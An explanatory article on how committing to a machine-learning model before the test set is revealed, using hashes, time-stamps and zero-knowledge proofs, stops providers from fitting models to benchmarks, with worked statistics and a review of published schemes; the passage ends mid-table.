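# Committing to a Model Before the Test Is Revealed: How It Stops Providers from Fitting a Model to the Benchmark

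## Why the order of model and test matters

In advance commitment, the maker of a machine-learning model fixes the model, and publishes evidence of having done so, before seeing the test questions. This is meant to stop the maker from fitting the model to the test. Companies publish test scores to show how well their models work, and other people treat those scores as evidence of how the models perform on cases outside the test. That inference is sound only if the test questions did not influence the model.

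*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. An insurance company uses a model to approve or deny claims. An outside auditor wants to check that the model decides claims accurately, but the company will not hand it over, partly for privacy and partly because competitors could profit from it. The company is protecting, above all, the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any input.

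In this case, the insurer is the provider, whose model is being tested, and the auditor is the evaluator. There is usually also a buyer, who relies on the score without having run the test. The buyer might be a customer choosing a policy or another insurer considering licensing the model. The provider's interests can differ sharply from the buyer's because every denied claim saves the insurer money. The insurer may therefore do best with a model that passes an accuracy test and then denies valid claims.

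### Measured error and true error

No evaluator can try a model on every claim that will ever arrive. The evaluator instead takes a test set, a limited number of claims with the correct decisions attached, and counts the mistakes. The population is the whole range of claims, with their frequencies, from which the test set comes. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) accordingly distinguishes an error on the test set from an error over the population. Writing h(x) for the model's answer to an input x, y for the correct answer and n for the number of test items, the definitions are:

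- **Measured error:** the number of test items for which h(x) ≠ y, divided by n.
- **True error:** the probability that h(x) ≠ y for an item drawn at random from the population.

The evaluator observes only the measured error, which can be very far from the true error that the buyer cares about. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a rule that stores past cases and gives each case the answer of the most similar stored one. The rule makes no mistakes on the stored cases, because the most similar stored case to each is itself, but it usually makes some on new cases. This is an extreme form of overfitting, in which a model matches the examples it was built from better than it matches the population.

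The ordinary precaution is to hold back some data for testing. Seldin warns that labeling data a "test set" offers no protection by itself: "It's not about how you call it, it's about how you use it!" Suppose a researcher tries one method on the held-back data, dislikes the result, then tries a neural network and keeps it because its error is lower. The test data have helped to select the model, so the measured error is no longer a fair estimate of the true error, even though the researcher did not cheat. A provider with money at stake has much stronger reasons to use test results to shape the model. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, counts gaming and overfitting among the familiar complaints about benchmarks, the test sets on which developers repeatedly compare their models.

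### Two timelines

The provider and the evaluator can go through the same steps in either of two orders.

| | Test shown, then model fixed | Model fixed, then test shown |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The evaluator shows the provider the test set | The provider finishes the model and commits to it |
| Next | The provider finishes the model and commits to it | The evaluator draws a test set and shows it to the provider |
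| End | The parties compute the score | The parties compute the score |
| What the provider can use while shaping the model | The test questions and their answers, plus anything known about the population | Only what is known about the population |

Luck and colleagues found that a broad class of published certification schemes reveals the test before the provider commits to a model. They called this order insecure and trained models that exploit it. In their own protocol, commit-sample-prove, the provider commits first.

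Seldin explains why the order matters with a thought experiment. Suppose one item in the test set is replaced with another from the same population. If the provider had already fixed the model, the swap doesn't change the model, and on average it doesn't change the score. For that model, a test item is therefore interchangeable with any future case. The measured error is then an unbiased estimate of the true error, meaning that the two are equal when averaged over all the test sets the evaluator might have drawn. If the provider shaped the model with the test in view, the swap could have led to a different model. The test items are then special cases, and the model's performance on them may not resemble its performance on anything else.

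When a provider sees the test before finishing its model, the model's error on the test can be far below its true error. Suppose a provider receives 1,000 yes/no questions with their answers, and submits a lookup table that returns the known answers to those questions and picks yes or no with equal probability for any other. The table scores 100% on the test. But if the population contains ten million questions, the table covers only one in ten thousand, and its true error is just under 50%.

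Now let the provider commit first. It fixes a model that guesses by tossing a coin, and the evaluator then draws 1,000 fresh questions. The expected score is 50%, but luck could push it higher, and the evaluator needs to know by how much. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that Seldin proves, gives a limit. For a model fixed in advance and n independently drawn questions, the probability that the score exceeds the model's true accuracy by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). To reach 60% the guesser must beat its true accuracy by 0.1, so the probability is at most

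exp(−2 × 1000 × 0.1²) = exp(−20),

or about 2 in a billion. Submitting the old lookup table would hardly help the provider. On average only a tenth of one question in the fresh test would appear on its list, and for the rest the table is just another coin-tosser.

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to the 100% score in the test-first case, so that score does not show that the lookup table is a good model. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives the reason. The inequality assumes that the model is fixed first and the test set is then drawn at random. For any such model, some test sets give a measured error far from the true error, but a random draw is very unlikely to produce one of them. When the test comes first, the test set has already been drawn before the provider starts work. The provider can then search all possible models for one whose measured error on that test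 set is far from its true error. Such a model exists for every test set, because the provider can always build a lookup table.

Committing to a model first removes the bias that comes from seeing the test, but the score is still only an estimate, and a small test makes it noisy. With 100 questions instead of 1,000, the upper bound on a guesser's chance of scoring at least 60% rises to exp(−2), about 14%, which few buyers would accept. *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that the typical gap between measured and true error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the gap takes four times as many.

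The provider can still study the subject before committing to a model. The insurer may look at as many old claims as it likes, and if it learns from them how to decide claims in general, the model's true error falls, which is what the buyer wants. The calculation does assume that the evaluator draws the fresh questions independently from the population that matters to the buyer. If an auditor samples only motor claims, a good score is no evidence about flood claims, even if the insurer committed to its model first.

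### Fixing a model with a hash

The model-first order binds a provider only if the evaluator can later confirm that the model under test is the one the provider fixed. The simplest method would be to deposit a copy with the evaluator, but our insurer refuses to do this. A commitment substitutes for the deposit. The draft textbook *Bitcoin and Cryptocurrency Technologies* compares it to sealing a value in an envelope and leaving it on a table in public view. Nobody else can read the contents, and the person who sealed them can no longer change them.

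The usual tool is a cryptographic hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the common function SHA-256). The same file always produces the same hash. A provider can commit to a model as follows:

1. The provider saves the model as a single file, containing the weights and whatever else affects its answers.
2. It generates a random string of 256 bits, which cryptographers call a nonce.
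3. It joins the random string to the model file and computes the hash of the two together.
4. It publishes the hash, which is the commitment, and keeps the file and the random string secret.
5. Later, to open the commitment, it gives the evaluator the file and the random string. The evaluator recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one.

If the hashes match, the evaluator can conclude that this is the file the provider committed to. This conclusion depends on binding, which means that nobody can feasibly find two different models, each with its own random string, that produce the same commitment. Binding follows from the collision resistance of the hash function, which means that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. Such pairs exist, since there are infinitely many possible files and only finitely many hashes, but finding one by brute force for a 256-bit hash takes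 about 2^128 attempts on average. *Bitcoin and Cryptocurrency Technologies* calculates that this would take more than 10^27 years at 10,000 attempts per second. A better method might be faster. Mathematicians have not proved that any hash function in practical use is collision-resistant, and researchers eventually found collisions in an older one, MD5.

The random string provides the other property, hiding, which means that nobody can work out the model from the commitment. In the textbook's coin-toss example, if someone publishes the hash of the word "heads" or the word "tails", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. A file of weights is usually much harder to guess, but an evaluator might suspect that the insurer has simply taken one of a few dozen freely available models. Without the random string, the evaluator could hash each of them and look for a match. Adding 256 random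 bits creates far too many combinations to try. The provider should also choose a new string for every commitment, because otherwise two commitments to the same model would be identical, revealing that the model had not changed.

The simple recipe above requires a hash function that both hides its input and resists collisions. Halevi and Micali's *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing* presents an efficient scheme that is provably secure assuming only collision resistance.

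A matching hash does not show when the provider computed it. A provider could read the test, tailor a model to it, compute the commitment and then post it on a web page with last month's date. The hash would match the model, and the evaluator would not know that the provider had seen the test first. An evaluator who receives the commitment in person before drawing the test needs no further evidence of the order, but a buyer who was not there does need evidence of when the commitment was made.

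*RFC 3161* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) specifies an internet protocol for this purpose. The provider sends the hash to a time-stamping authority, a third party that both sides trust, and the authority returns a signed token containing the time. The token is evidence that the data existed before that moment. The authority receives only the hash, so the insurer's model stays secret. If no single authority is trusted enough, the time-stamping service can link its certificates, as *Bitcoin and Cryptocurrency Technologies* explains. Each certificate then includes a hash of the previous one, which makes their order, the part that matters for testing, very hard to change afterwards.

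Under the timestamping protocol of Adams and colleagues, the token does not identify who requested it, and a provider can timestamp fifty models and later reveal whichever one suits the test. The evaluator should therefore require a single designated commitment. The buyer also needs some assurance that the test is newer than the commitment, because the timestamp does not help if the questions had already leaked when the provider committed to the model.

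### Proving a score without opening the model

Opening a commitment reveals the weights to the evaluator, which the insurer wanted to avoid. If the provider never opens the commitment, the evaluator needs another way to check that the hidden model produced the score. A zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that a statement about secret data is true while revealing nothing else about the data, provides that check.

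A standard illustration of proving a claim without revealing the secret behind it uses two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind evaluator who cannot tell them apart. The provider wants to prove that the colours differ without saying which ball is which. The evaluator puts the balls behind their back, swaps them or leaves them alone, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the provider can answer correctly every time. If the balls were identical, the provider could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly in all 20 of 20 rounds would be about one in a million. The evaluator is therefore convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red. Order matters here too, because a provider who knew the swaps in advance could pass with two identical balls.

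In the insurer's case, the statement might be: "I hold a model and a random string that together produce the published commitment, and this model gets at most 5% of these test questions wrong." The commitment and the test questions are public, while the model and the random string stay private. Luck and colleagues list three requirements for the proof: an honest provider with a true statement can always convince the evaluator, a provider without a model that fits the statement fails except with a very small probability, and the exchange reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the statement. The evaluator thus gets the same assurance as from opening the file and rerunning the test, without receiving the file.

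Researchers have already combined these techniques outside machine learning. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a quantum circuit for a calculation on elliptic curves, which many cryptocurrencies depend on, but keeps the circuit secret. To show that the circuit works, the researchers wrote a program that hashes it, derives 9,024 test inputs from the hash and simulates the circuit on all of them. They ran the program inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that produces a proof that a program ran correctly, and published the proof. Because the test inputs depend on the circuit, nobody can know them before the circuit is fixed, so the model-first order holds without an evaluator to enforce it. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), an open competition to improve such circuits, derives its tests in the same way and acknowledges a weakness. An entrant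 can repeatedly make harmless changes to a circuit, each of which produces a new test set, until one of the sets happens to favor the circuit.

A zero-knowledge proof does not help if the provider saw the test before committing to a model. Luck and colleagues point out that the guarantee against cheating applies only to one fixed statement, which includes a particular test set. A provider who had read the 1,000 questions could commit to the lookup table and prove, in zero knowledge, that it scores 100%. The proof would be valid even though the model would guess at random on new claims.

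## The case for proving a score on a public test set

A model that has memorised a test does earn its score. The researchers who built proofs of accuracy were worried about a cruder fraud, in which the provider makes the score up. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) explain in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that a provider usually publishes its model's outputs on a test set, or just an average, and that a dishonest one can easily invent either. Outsiders can rerun the test if the model's weights are public, but otherwise they have to take the figure on trust. Auditors can sometimes send questions to a closed model over the internet, but this is expensive, and it doesn't work for models that the public cannot reach, such as software that screens job applications.

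Suppose our insurer announces that its model scored 95% on a public set of 1,000 old claims. Without a proof, a buyer can't distinguish this insurer from one that advertises 95% for a model that scored 75%. A zero-knowledge proof tied to a commitment prevents the insurer from inventing outputs or miscounting them, while keeping its weights secret. The insurer also can't combine the best answers of several models, because every answer has to come from the same committed weights. It can't drop the hard claims either, because the buyer has the full list.

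When a test set is public, anyone can read the questions, dispute a wrong label, and compare two providers on the same items, without relying on whoever holds the test. South and colleagues argue that readers need to know which dataset a provider used to understand a score, and that results on an undisclosed one are "information-free in a vacuum". In *pvCNN*, Weng, Weng and colleagues (2022) instead designed a system in which a developer proves a model's performance on non-public data from several testers.

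### From decision trees to neural networks

Zhang and colleagues started this line of research in 2020 with decision trees, models that reach an answer through a chain of yes/no questions about the input. The provider commits to its tree and proves that the tree's error on a test set is below a threshold. As Luck and colleagues point out, the check does not involve the training data, so the evaluator learns nothing about how the provider built the tree.

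*zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) moved on to convolutional neural networks, which are widely used for images. Its basic proof shows that a secret network computed a particular prediction, and an extension proves the network's accuracy on a public dataset. For VGG16, a network with 15 million parameters, proving one prediction took 88.3 seconds and checking the proof took 59.3 milliseconds. The accuracy proof covered 20 images.

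Wang and Hoang (2023), in *ezDPS*, dealt with a whole pipeline, which cleans up the input, extracts its main features and then classifies it. The provider commits to the parameters of all three stages. Their proof of accuracy also hides which questions the model got right. For a claim of at least 95% on 1,000 questions, it works roughly as follows:

1. The provider proves, for each question, that its answer comes from the committed model.
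2. It numbers the answers and the correct labels, then rearranges both lists in the same way, so that the questions it got right come first.
3. It proves that the first 950 entries in the two rearranged lists agree.
4. It proves that each rearranged list has the same entries as the original, and that the two rearrangements match.

The last step uses a short algebraic test. To show that a list v′ is a rearrangement of a list v, the provider shows that

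(v₁ − α)(v₂ − α)…(vₙ − α) = (v′₁ − α)(v′₂ − α)…(v′ₙ − α)

for a number α that the evaluator picks at random. If the lists have the same entries, the two products are equal for every α. If not, they can agree for at most n values of α, out of a range so large that the evaluator will almost certainly pick one that exposes the difference. The provider never has to prove that the other 50 answers are wrong, which would cost more, so the proof establishes a minimum score and not an exact one.

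Wang and Hoang tried this on 64 images of faces. Tests of 20 or 64 items show that the proof system works, but a buyer would learn little about a model from them, even if the questions were fresh. If a model guesses at random on yes/no questions, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that its chance of scoring at least 60% is at most 67% with 20 questions and at most 28% with 64.

### How South and colleagues certify an evaluation

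Wang and Hoang designed their proofs for particular algorithms, but South and colleagues wanted a system that could handle almost any model and protect users from a dishonest provider. In their threat model, the provider might claim to have a better model than it does, such as one that scores 100% on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Or it might have a good model but serve customers a different one. The user can detect this substitution by asking for another proof against the same published hash.

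The evaluation uses zkSNARKs, zero-knowledge proofs that are short and that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the provider. It goes like this:

1. The provider saves the finished model in a standard format called ONNX. A toolkit named ezkl translates it into a circuit, a list of arithmetic conditions that the model's calculations must satisfy. The toolkit also produces a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them.
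2. The provider selects a test set and runs the model on it in the ordinary way, recording every input and output.
3. For each input, it produces a proof that the model with the secret weights gives the recorded output. The proof includes a hash of the weights, which serves as the commitment.
4. It bundles the proofs into an attestation and publishes it.
5. A reader checks each proof, confirms that the hash is the same throughout, compares the outputs with the correct answers and works out the score.

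The provider can bundle the proofs in three ways. The simplest is to put them all in one file. Readers then see every output and can calculate other measures, for example to check whether a face-recognition model with good overall accuracy does worse on some groups of people. But a competitor could use the same outputs to train a copycat model. Alternatively, the provider can make one further proof that all the others are valid, which takes more computation and still reveals the outputs. Or it can build a special circuit that publishes only the final score. This keeps the outputs private, but someone then has to audit the code that calculates the score, and readers can no longer look for weaknesses that don't show up in the score.

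South and colleagues tested the system on models ranging from a simple regression to nanoGPT, a small language model. They estimate the time for a whole test by multiplying the time for one proof by the number of items. The last column shows this calculation for 1,000 items with one output each.

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Time for 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 30 | 0.1 seconds | 2 minutes |
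| Simple neural network | 3,600 | 0.3 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Small convolutional network | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 52 minutes |
| LSTM (a network for sequences) | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 10 hours |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 39 hours |
| nanoGPT | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 32 days |

The provider does nearly all of this work, since checking a proof took less than three seconds even for nanoGPT. A language model needs a separate proof for every token, the word or piece of a word it produces at each step, so the 32 days would be enough for 1,000 multiple-choice answers but not 1,000 paragraphs. The provider can run the proofs in parallel if it has enough machines, but the proving key for nanoGPT alone was 219 gigabytes. South and colleagues accept that such limits rule out frontier models for now.

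The results depend on a proof system whose public parameters many people generate together. Anyone who recovered all the secret random numbers from that process could forge proofs, but a single participant can prevent this by destroying their share.

The other condition concerns rounding. The circuit works with rounded numbers, so the provider proves the score of a rounded version of the model. Wang and Hoang found that similar rounding lowered their pipeline's accuracy by about 1% to 2%. South and colleagues recommend adjusting the rounding on the test set until the outputs perform as required, before generating the proofs. This probably has little effect on the score, but it means the provider uses the test questions while finalising what it will prove.

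Later researchers have made the proofs faster and more private. Earlier schemes for convolutional networks kept the weights secret but revealed the architecture, including the number and order of the layers. An announcement from the International Association for Cryptologic Research, IACR (2025), describes a scheme that lets the provider commit to the architecture as well without revealing it. In a batch of 64 proofs for VGG16, it was 2.3 times faster than zkCNN. However, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) rated ezkl the most mature open-source library of its kind but not yet suitable for production.

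### What a proved score establishes

If a provider has published a commitment and a valid proof, the evaluator can conclude that the provider holds a model matching the commitment, and that the model's measured error on this test set is no higher than the stated rate. The proof does not cover the model's true error, which is what the buyer cares about. Two insurers could publish valid proofs of 95% accuracy on the same 1,000 claims, one with a model that has learned to judge claims and the other with a model that has memorised most of the answers. The buyer could not tell from the proofs which model was which.

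Defenders of these proofs can fairly reply that researchers never promised more than a correctly computed score. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, define "verifiable testing" as certifying that a provider computed a reported metric from the committed model and the declared test set, using a specified procedure. Wang and Hoang write that their proof "is given only for a specific test set" and leave a more reliable measure of accuracy to future research. South and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could overfit a model to the benchmark, serve that same model and pass every check, even though the model is bad. They write that an attestation "is only as useful as the evaluation itself". Even Luck and colleagues, who attack such schemes, do not consider the cryptography broken.

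A provider can fit a model to a public benchmark whether or not it proves the score, but it may also have invented an unproved score. A buyer who understands the limits of the proof is therefore better off with it.

Some of the proposed uses go further than the defence allows. Wang and Hoang suggest that service providers could use their scheme to prove that a model is "of high quality", and that people who buy and sell models could use it to check quality before paying, but those buyers care about future cases. Wang and Hoang also suggest using it to confirm research claims, by proving that a model with the stated accuracy exists. But a lookup table scores 100% on any public test set without contradictory labels, so everyone already knows that such a model exists. The proof is informative only if the buyer has some other reason to think that the provider did not build the model around the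 test.

The commitment could supply that reason if the provider made it before the test questions were available. In a tutorial on proving accuracy, Pan, Ho and Palacci explain that without an earlier commitment, a provider could pass with a set of rules that returns the public answers. They therefore want the provider to commit before seeing any data. But their example uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that has been public for decades, so anyone who commits to a digit-recognition model today could already have downloaded the test.

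None of the four main schemes closes this gap. Luck and colleagues reviewed nine certification papers and found that the first three in the table below do not describe the audit in enough detail to judge whether a provider could exploit the test data, though they do point to public datasets.

| Scheme | What the provider commits to | What it proves | When the test data become known |
|---|---|---|---|
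| Zhang and colleagues (2020) | A decision tree | Its error on the test set is below a threshold | Not specified; public datasets expected |
| Liu and colleagues | A convolutional network | Its accuracy on a public dataset | Not specified; public datasets expected |
| Wang and Hoang | The parameters of all three pipeline stages | At least a stated accuracy on a public dataset | Before the proof; no requirement that the commitment come first |
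| South and colleagues | The weights, through a hash | Each output, from which readers can work out the score | The provider selects the dataset after setting up the model, but it may have been public for years |

In one situation, a score on a known test set does limit the true error: when the model is too small to store the answers. Take the regression with 30 parameters, and suppose that each parameter occupies 16 bits. There are then at most 2^480 possible models. Hoeffding's inequality applies to each of them separately, and adding up the probabilities shows that the chance of any of them beating its true accuracy by ε or more on n randomly drawn questions is at most

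2^480 × exp(−2nε²).

With 20,000 questions and ε = 0.1, this is about exp(−67), which is negligible. Even a provider that used the test to search through all of those models could not gain ten percentage points, as long as it had not designed the architecture around the questions. South and colleagues' system reveals the general architecture, so a buyer may be able to judge how small the model is. But the small convolutional network, with 19,800 parameters, would need about 11 million questions for the same guarantee, and for larger models the bound is useless in practice.

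For larger models, reusing the published hash is a better prospect. South and colleagues note that a provider can produce a new attestation for a model later, for instance when someone suspects a bias that the original test did not cover, and that a user could supply the new test set. The second evaluation takes as much computation as the first, but it follows the model-first order if the user draws the new questions after the provider has published the hash.

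## The case for committing first and drawing the test afterwards

A buyer who supplies new questions after the provider has published a hash of the model can measure its accuracy on questions the provider couldn't have fitted it to, which a public benchmark cannot show. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) uses this order in a procedure for selling deep neural networks (DNNs) or their predictions. The buyer wants to know how accurate the model is before paying, and the provider wants to keep the weights secret. Neither trusts the other, so both put money at risk.

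### A sale in five steps

Suppose the buyer asks our insurer for a model that is at least 95% accurate. The sale then goes as follows:

1. The insurer publishes a hash of its weights, together with the keys for the proofs, which fix the model's architecture. The buyer publishes a hash of its test set, including the correct answers.
2. Both sides pay a deposit into escrow, where a program holds the money and releases it according to agreed rules.
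3. The buyer sends the test set to the insurer, which can continue or withdraw.
4. If the insurer continues, it sends the buyer its model's answer to every question, with zero-knowledge proofs that the committed weights produced those answers.
5. The buyer checks the proofs and works out the score. If the score reaches 95%, the buyer pays the insurer for the proofs. If it doesn't, the insurer forfeits its deposit to the buyer.

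The insurer first sees the questions in step 3, after the published hash has fixed its weights.

The buyer's commitment protects the insurer. Without it, a buyer could wait for the answers in step 4, declare some of the right ones wrong and collect the deposit. The published hash fixes the correct answers before the insurer sends anything, so anyone settling a dispute can check which answers the buyer started with. It also stops the buyer from swapping in harder questions once the deposits are in. The buyer should add a random string before hashing, as the provider does, so that an insurer with a large archive of old claims can't guess the questions and check its guesses against the hash.

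Kang and colleagues set the payments using three costs per question: E for obtaining a question with its correct answer, Z for proving one output, and P for running the model. They require E > Z > P. Suppose a test has N = 600 claims, with invented prices of E = $2, Z = $0.50 and P = $0.01. Each side deposits 2 × N × E = $2,400, plus a small escrow fee that the table leaves out. The buyer has also spent $1,200 gathering the claims.

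| What the insurer does | Payment | Insurer's result after costs | Buyer's result after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraws in step 3 | Buyer pays N × P = $6 | $0 | −$1,206 |
| Proves a score of 95% or more | Buyer pays 2 × N × Z = $600 | +$294 | −$1,800 |
| Continues, but proves a lower score | Insurer pays 2 × N × E = $2,400 | −$2,706 | +$1,200 |

An insurer with a good model earns a little from the test and can then sell the model. The last row shows that the buyer profits when the insurer continues and fails, which is why the buyer might cheat. Kang and colleagues answer that the insurer can run its model on the questions in step 3, for $6, and continue only if it knows it will pass. This protects honest insurers, but it also lets an insurer with a bad model withdraw after seeing the test.

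To stop one company from posing as many, Kang and colleagues also require the provider to stake 1,000 × N₁ × E for each model, where N₁ is part of the N questions. In the later version submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR, *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024), N₁ depends on the model's economic value. With N₁ = 100 and our invented prices, the stake is $200,000. The protocol is only worth joining if the sale is worth more than that, so it would suit an insurer licensing its main claims model better than a small developer selling a cheap one.

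A longer version of the protocol gives N₁ a second use. The provider picks 100 of the 600 questions at random, sees only those, and decides whether to continue. The buyer then sends the other 500, and if the provider withdraws after that, it loses its whole deposit. The provider proves its outputs on these 500 questions, which would cost the buyer $502 at our prices. Because the provider picks the first batch, a dishonest buyer can't fill it with easy questions to lure the provider into continuing. The buyer also benefits, because the provider has to decide before it sees the 500 questions used for the test.

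### An earlier patent with the same order

IBM proposed this order before Kang and colleagues did, in US patent 11,481,680, which it applied for in April 2020 and received in October 2022. The patent, *Verifying Confidential Machine Learning Models* (Dayama, Singh and colleagues, 2022), describes a marketplace where customers request models and providers prove how well their models perform without revealing them. A patent's claims are the numbered statements that define what it protects. The four claims in this patent that don't depend on other claims all list the provider's commitment first, then the release of the test data, then the proof.

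Claim 18, the clearest of the four, describes a competition. The organiser commits to a training set and a test set, then reveals only the training set. The competitors build their models and commit to them. The organiser then reveals the test set, the competitors report their scores with zero-knowledge proofs, and the organiser checks the proofs and picks a winner. As in Kang and colleagues' protocol, both sides commit, so the organiser can't change the test after the competitors have submitted their commitments.

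The other three claims describe revealing the test data to the "requestor", the customer who supplied it, and obtaining the proof from the requestor too. This looks like a drafting error, with "requestor" written for "provider", because the provider makes the proof in the rest of the patent. Dayama and colleagues also list, among the benefits of their method, that a customer can keep its test data secret until a provider has submitted a model. A standard passage in the patent allows the steps in its flowcharts to run in a different order, but revealing the test data before the model is submitted would remove that benefit.

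The patent describes committing to a model before the test is revealed, but it doesn't establish what a passing score implies about future cases. None of its claims requires the test set to be a random sample or specifies its size. Its worked example is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds the results.

### Commit-sample-prove

Kang and colleagues prove that if their protocol runs to the end, the model reached the target on the buyer's test set. They also calculate how many questions a buyer needs to estimate accuracy in general, so they clearly had future cases in mind, but they never combine the statistics and the cryptography into a single guarantee. Luck and colleagues credit them with getting "the core design right" and supply the missing theorem. Their own protocol has three steps:

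1. **Commit.** The provider computes a commitment from its model and a random string, and sends it to the evaluator.
2. **Sample.** The evaluator draws n questions independently from the population and sends them to the provider with the correct answers.
3. **Prove.** The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes an agreed check on those questions.

In Kang and colleagues' protocol, the test set already exists when the provider commits to a model, so somebody could have leaked it. In Luck and colleagues' protocol, the evaluator draws the test set after the provider commits, so there is nothing to leak beforehand. The evaluator also learns only that the model passed, whereas the buyer in Kang and colleagues' protocol sees every answer. However, Luck and colleagues assume that the evaluator follows the protocol and don't require it to commit to anything, so the provider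 has no protection against an evaluator who picks unfair questions.

The theorem involves three conditions, which are easy to confuse. Here t is the highest error rate the buyer wants to accept, and δ is a margin.

| | Condition | With t = 5% and δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Check on the sample | The measured error is at most t + δ | At most 7% |
| Property wanted over the population | The true error is at most t | At most 5% |
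| Relaxed property over the population | The true error is at most t + 2δ | At most 9% |

The evaluator would like to accept exactly those models whose true error is at most 5%. No sample of practical size can reliably tell a true error of 5% from one of 5.1%, so the protocol leaves a margin for chance. The check accepts measured errors up to 7%, because a good model's measured error can be higher than its true error. Measured error can also be lower than true error, so a pass is strong evidence only that the true error is at most 9%.

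The theorem assumes that the check is reasonably reliable for each possible model, taken separately:

- If a model has the property wanted, it fails the check with probability at most p₁.
- If a model lacks even the relaxed property, it passes the check with probability at most p₂.

Suppose also that the commitment is binding and hiding, and that a provider can prove a false statement with probability at most κ. Luck and colleagues show that a provider whose model has the desired property then passes with probability at least 1 − p₁. A provider whose model lacks the relaxed property passes with probability at most about κ + p₂, however it built the model and even if it cheats during the proof. The provider also can't change its model after committing.

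The evaluator learns nothing about the model except that it passed. Strictly, this result requires p₁ to be negligible, because when a good model fails, the evaluator learns something about how it did on the sample. Luck and colleagues prove the result for an evaluator who follows the rules but tries to learn more about the model. They note that, with a stronger proof system, it also holds for an evaluator who breaks the rules.

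The theorem works with any suitable commitment and proof system. Luck et al. point out that the accuracy proofs by Zhang et al., Liu et al., and Wang and Hoang can all serve as the third step. A provider that already has one of these systems can follow the model-first order without new cryptography, but it needs an evaluator who can supply fresh questions with reliable answers. A provider willing to publish its weights can do so before the draw, and the evaluator can then check the score without a commitment or a zero-knowledge proof.

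### Why the theorem holds

Suppose first that each commitment could have come from only one model. Once the provider has sent the commitment, it can use only that model in the proof. The evaluator then draws the questions independently of the model, so a model whose true error is above 9% passes the check with probability at most p₂. The provider could otherwise pass only by proving a false statement, which adds at most κ to this probability.

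In a real commitment scheme, many models share each hash, and binding means only that nobody can feasibly find two models with the same hash. Luck and colleagues therefore need a longer argument, which treats the provider as a program that one can run, rewind and run again.

The argument uses an extractor, a procedure that can recover the model from any provider program able to produce valid proofs. Extractors exist only inside the mathematical argument. A real evaluator can't use one, because it can't rewind the provider. The argument goes like this:

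1. Run the provider until it sends its commitment.
2. Draw a test set, let the provider prove that it passed, and extract the model it used.
3. Rewind to the moment just after the commitment, draw another test set, and extract a model again. Repeat this step until the extraction succeeds.
4. Compare the two models.

If the models differ, the provider's program has produced two models for the same commitment, which breaks binding and so happens with negligible probability. If they are the same, the first run identified the model before the second test set existed. The second test set is therefore independent of the model, and the chance that a model with a true error above 9% passes is again at most p₂. Luck and colleagues also show that the extractor needs only two attempts on average, successful or failed, so the argument doesn't depend on an infeasibly long computation.

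This argument would fail if the evaluator revealed the test before the provider committed. Rewinding to just after the commitment would then leave the test unchanged, and the provider's model could depend on every question in it.

### How many questions the evaluator needs

For accuracy, Hoeffding's inequality supplies p₁ and p₂. A model with a true error above t + 2δ passes only if its measured error is at most t + δ, which means that luck has improved its result by more than δ. A model with a true error of at most t fails only if luck has worsened its result by more than δ. Luck and colleagues limit both probabilities to

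2 × exp(−2nδ²).

The factor of 2 comes from a version of the inequality that covers errors in either direction. Each case needs only one direction, so the factor could be dropped.

Suppose the evaluator sets an error limit of 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, draws 10,000 claims, and accepts the insurer's model if it gets at most 700 of them wrong. A model with a true error above 9% passes with probability at most 2 × exp(−8), or about 0.0007, and a model with a true error of 5% or less fails with at most the same probability.

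For a margin of 1%, the evaluator needs 40,000 claims. It accepts a model that makes at most 2,400 mistakes (6%), and any model with a true error above 7% again has at most a 0.0007 probability of passing.

The theorem does not cover models whose true error lies between the two limits, and an insurer can exploit this without knowing any of the questions. Suppose it has a model with a true error of 5% and deliberately makes it wrongly deny more claims, raising the true error to 6.5%. With 10,000 questions and a 7% cut-off, this model passes about 98% of the time. With 40,000 questions and a 6% cut-off, the insurer could raise the true error only to about 5.75% for the same chance of passing. If the insurer handles a million claims a year, the larger test reduces the extra mistakes it can add at that chance of passing from about 15,000 a year to about 7,500.

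A buyer who can't tolerate a true error above 5% can shift the limits instead. With t = 1% and δ = 2%, the evaluator accepts a measured error of up to 3%, and a pass is strong evidence that the true error is at most 5%. But only providers with a true error of 1% or less can be confident of passing. The buyer and the provider have to agree on who bears the uncertainty, or pay for a larger test.

Kang and colleagues ask for less certainty. They allow a 5% chance that a model's measured accuracy exceeds its true accuracy by more than the margin, and calculate that the buyer needs 600 questions for a margin of 5%, 2,396 for 2.5% and 14,979 for 1%. The formula they print for this probability is exp(−2 × margin² / N), which can't be right, because it would make a larger test less reliable. The 2024 version of *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* repeats the mistake. The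 correct bound is

exp(−2N × margin²),

and their sample sizes match it, so the slip affects only the printed formula. The table compares their standard with that of Luck and colleagues, using the same formulas to fill in the margins that each group left out.

| Margin | Questions for a 5% chance of error (Kang and colleagues) | Questions for a 0.07% chance of error (Luck and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
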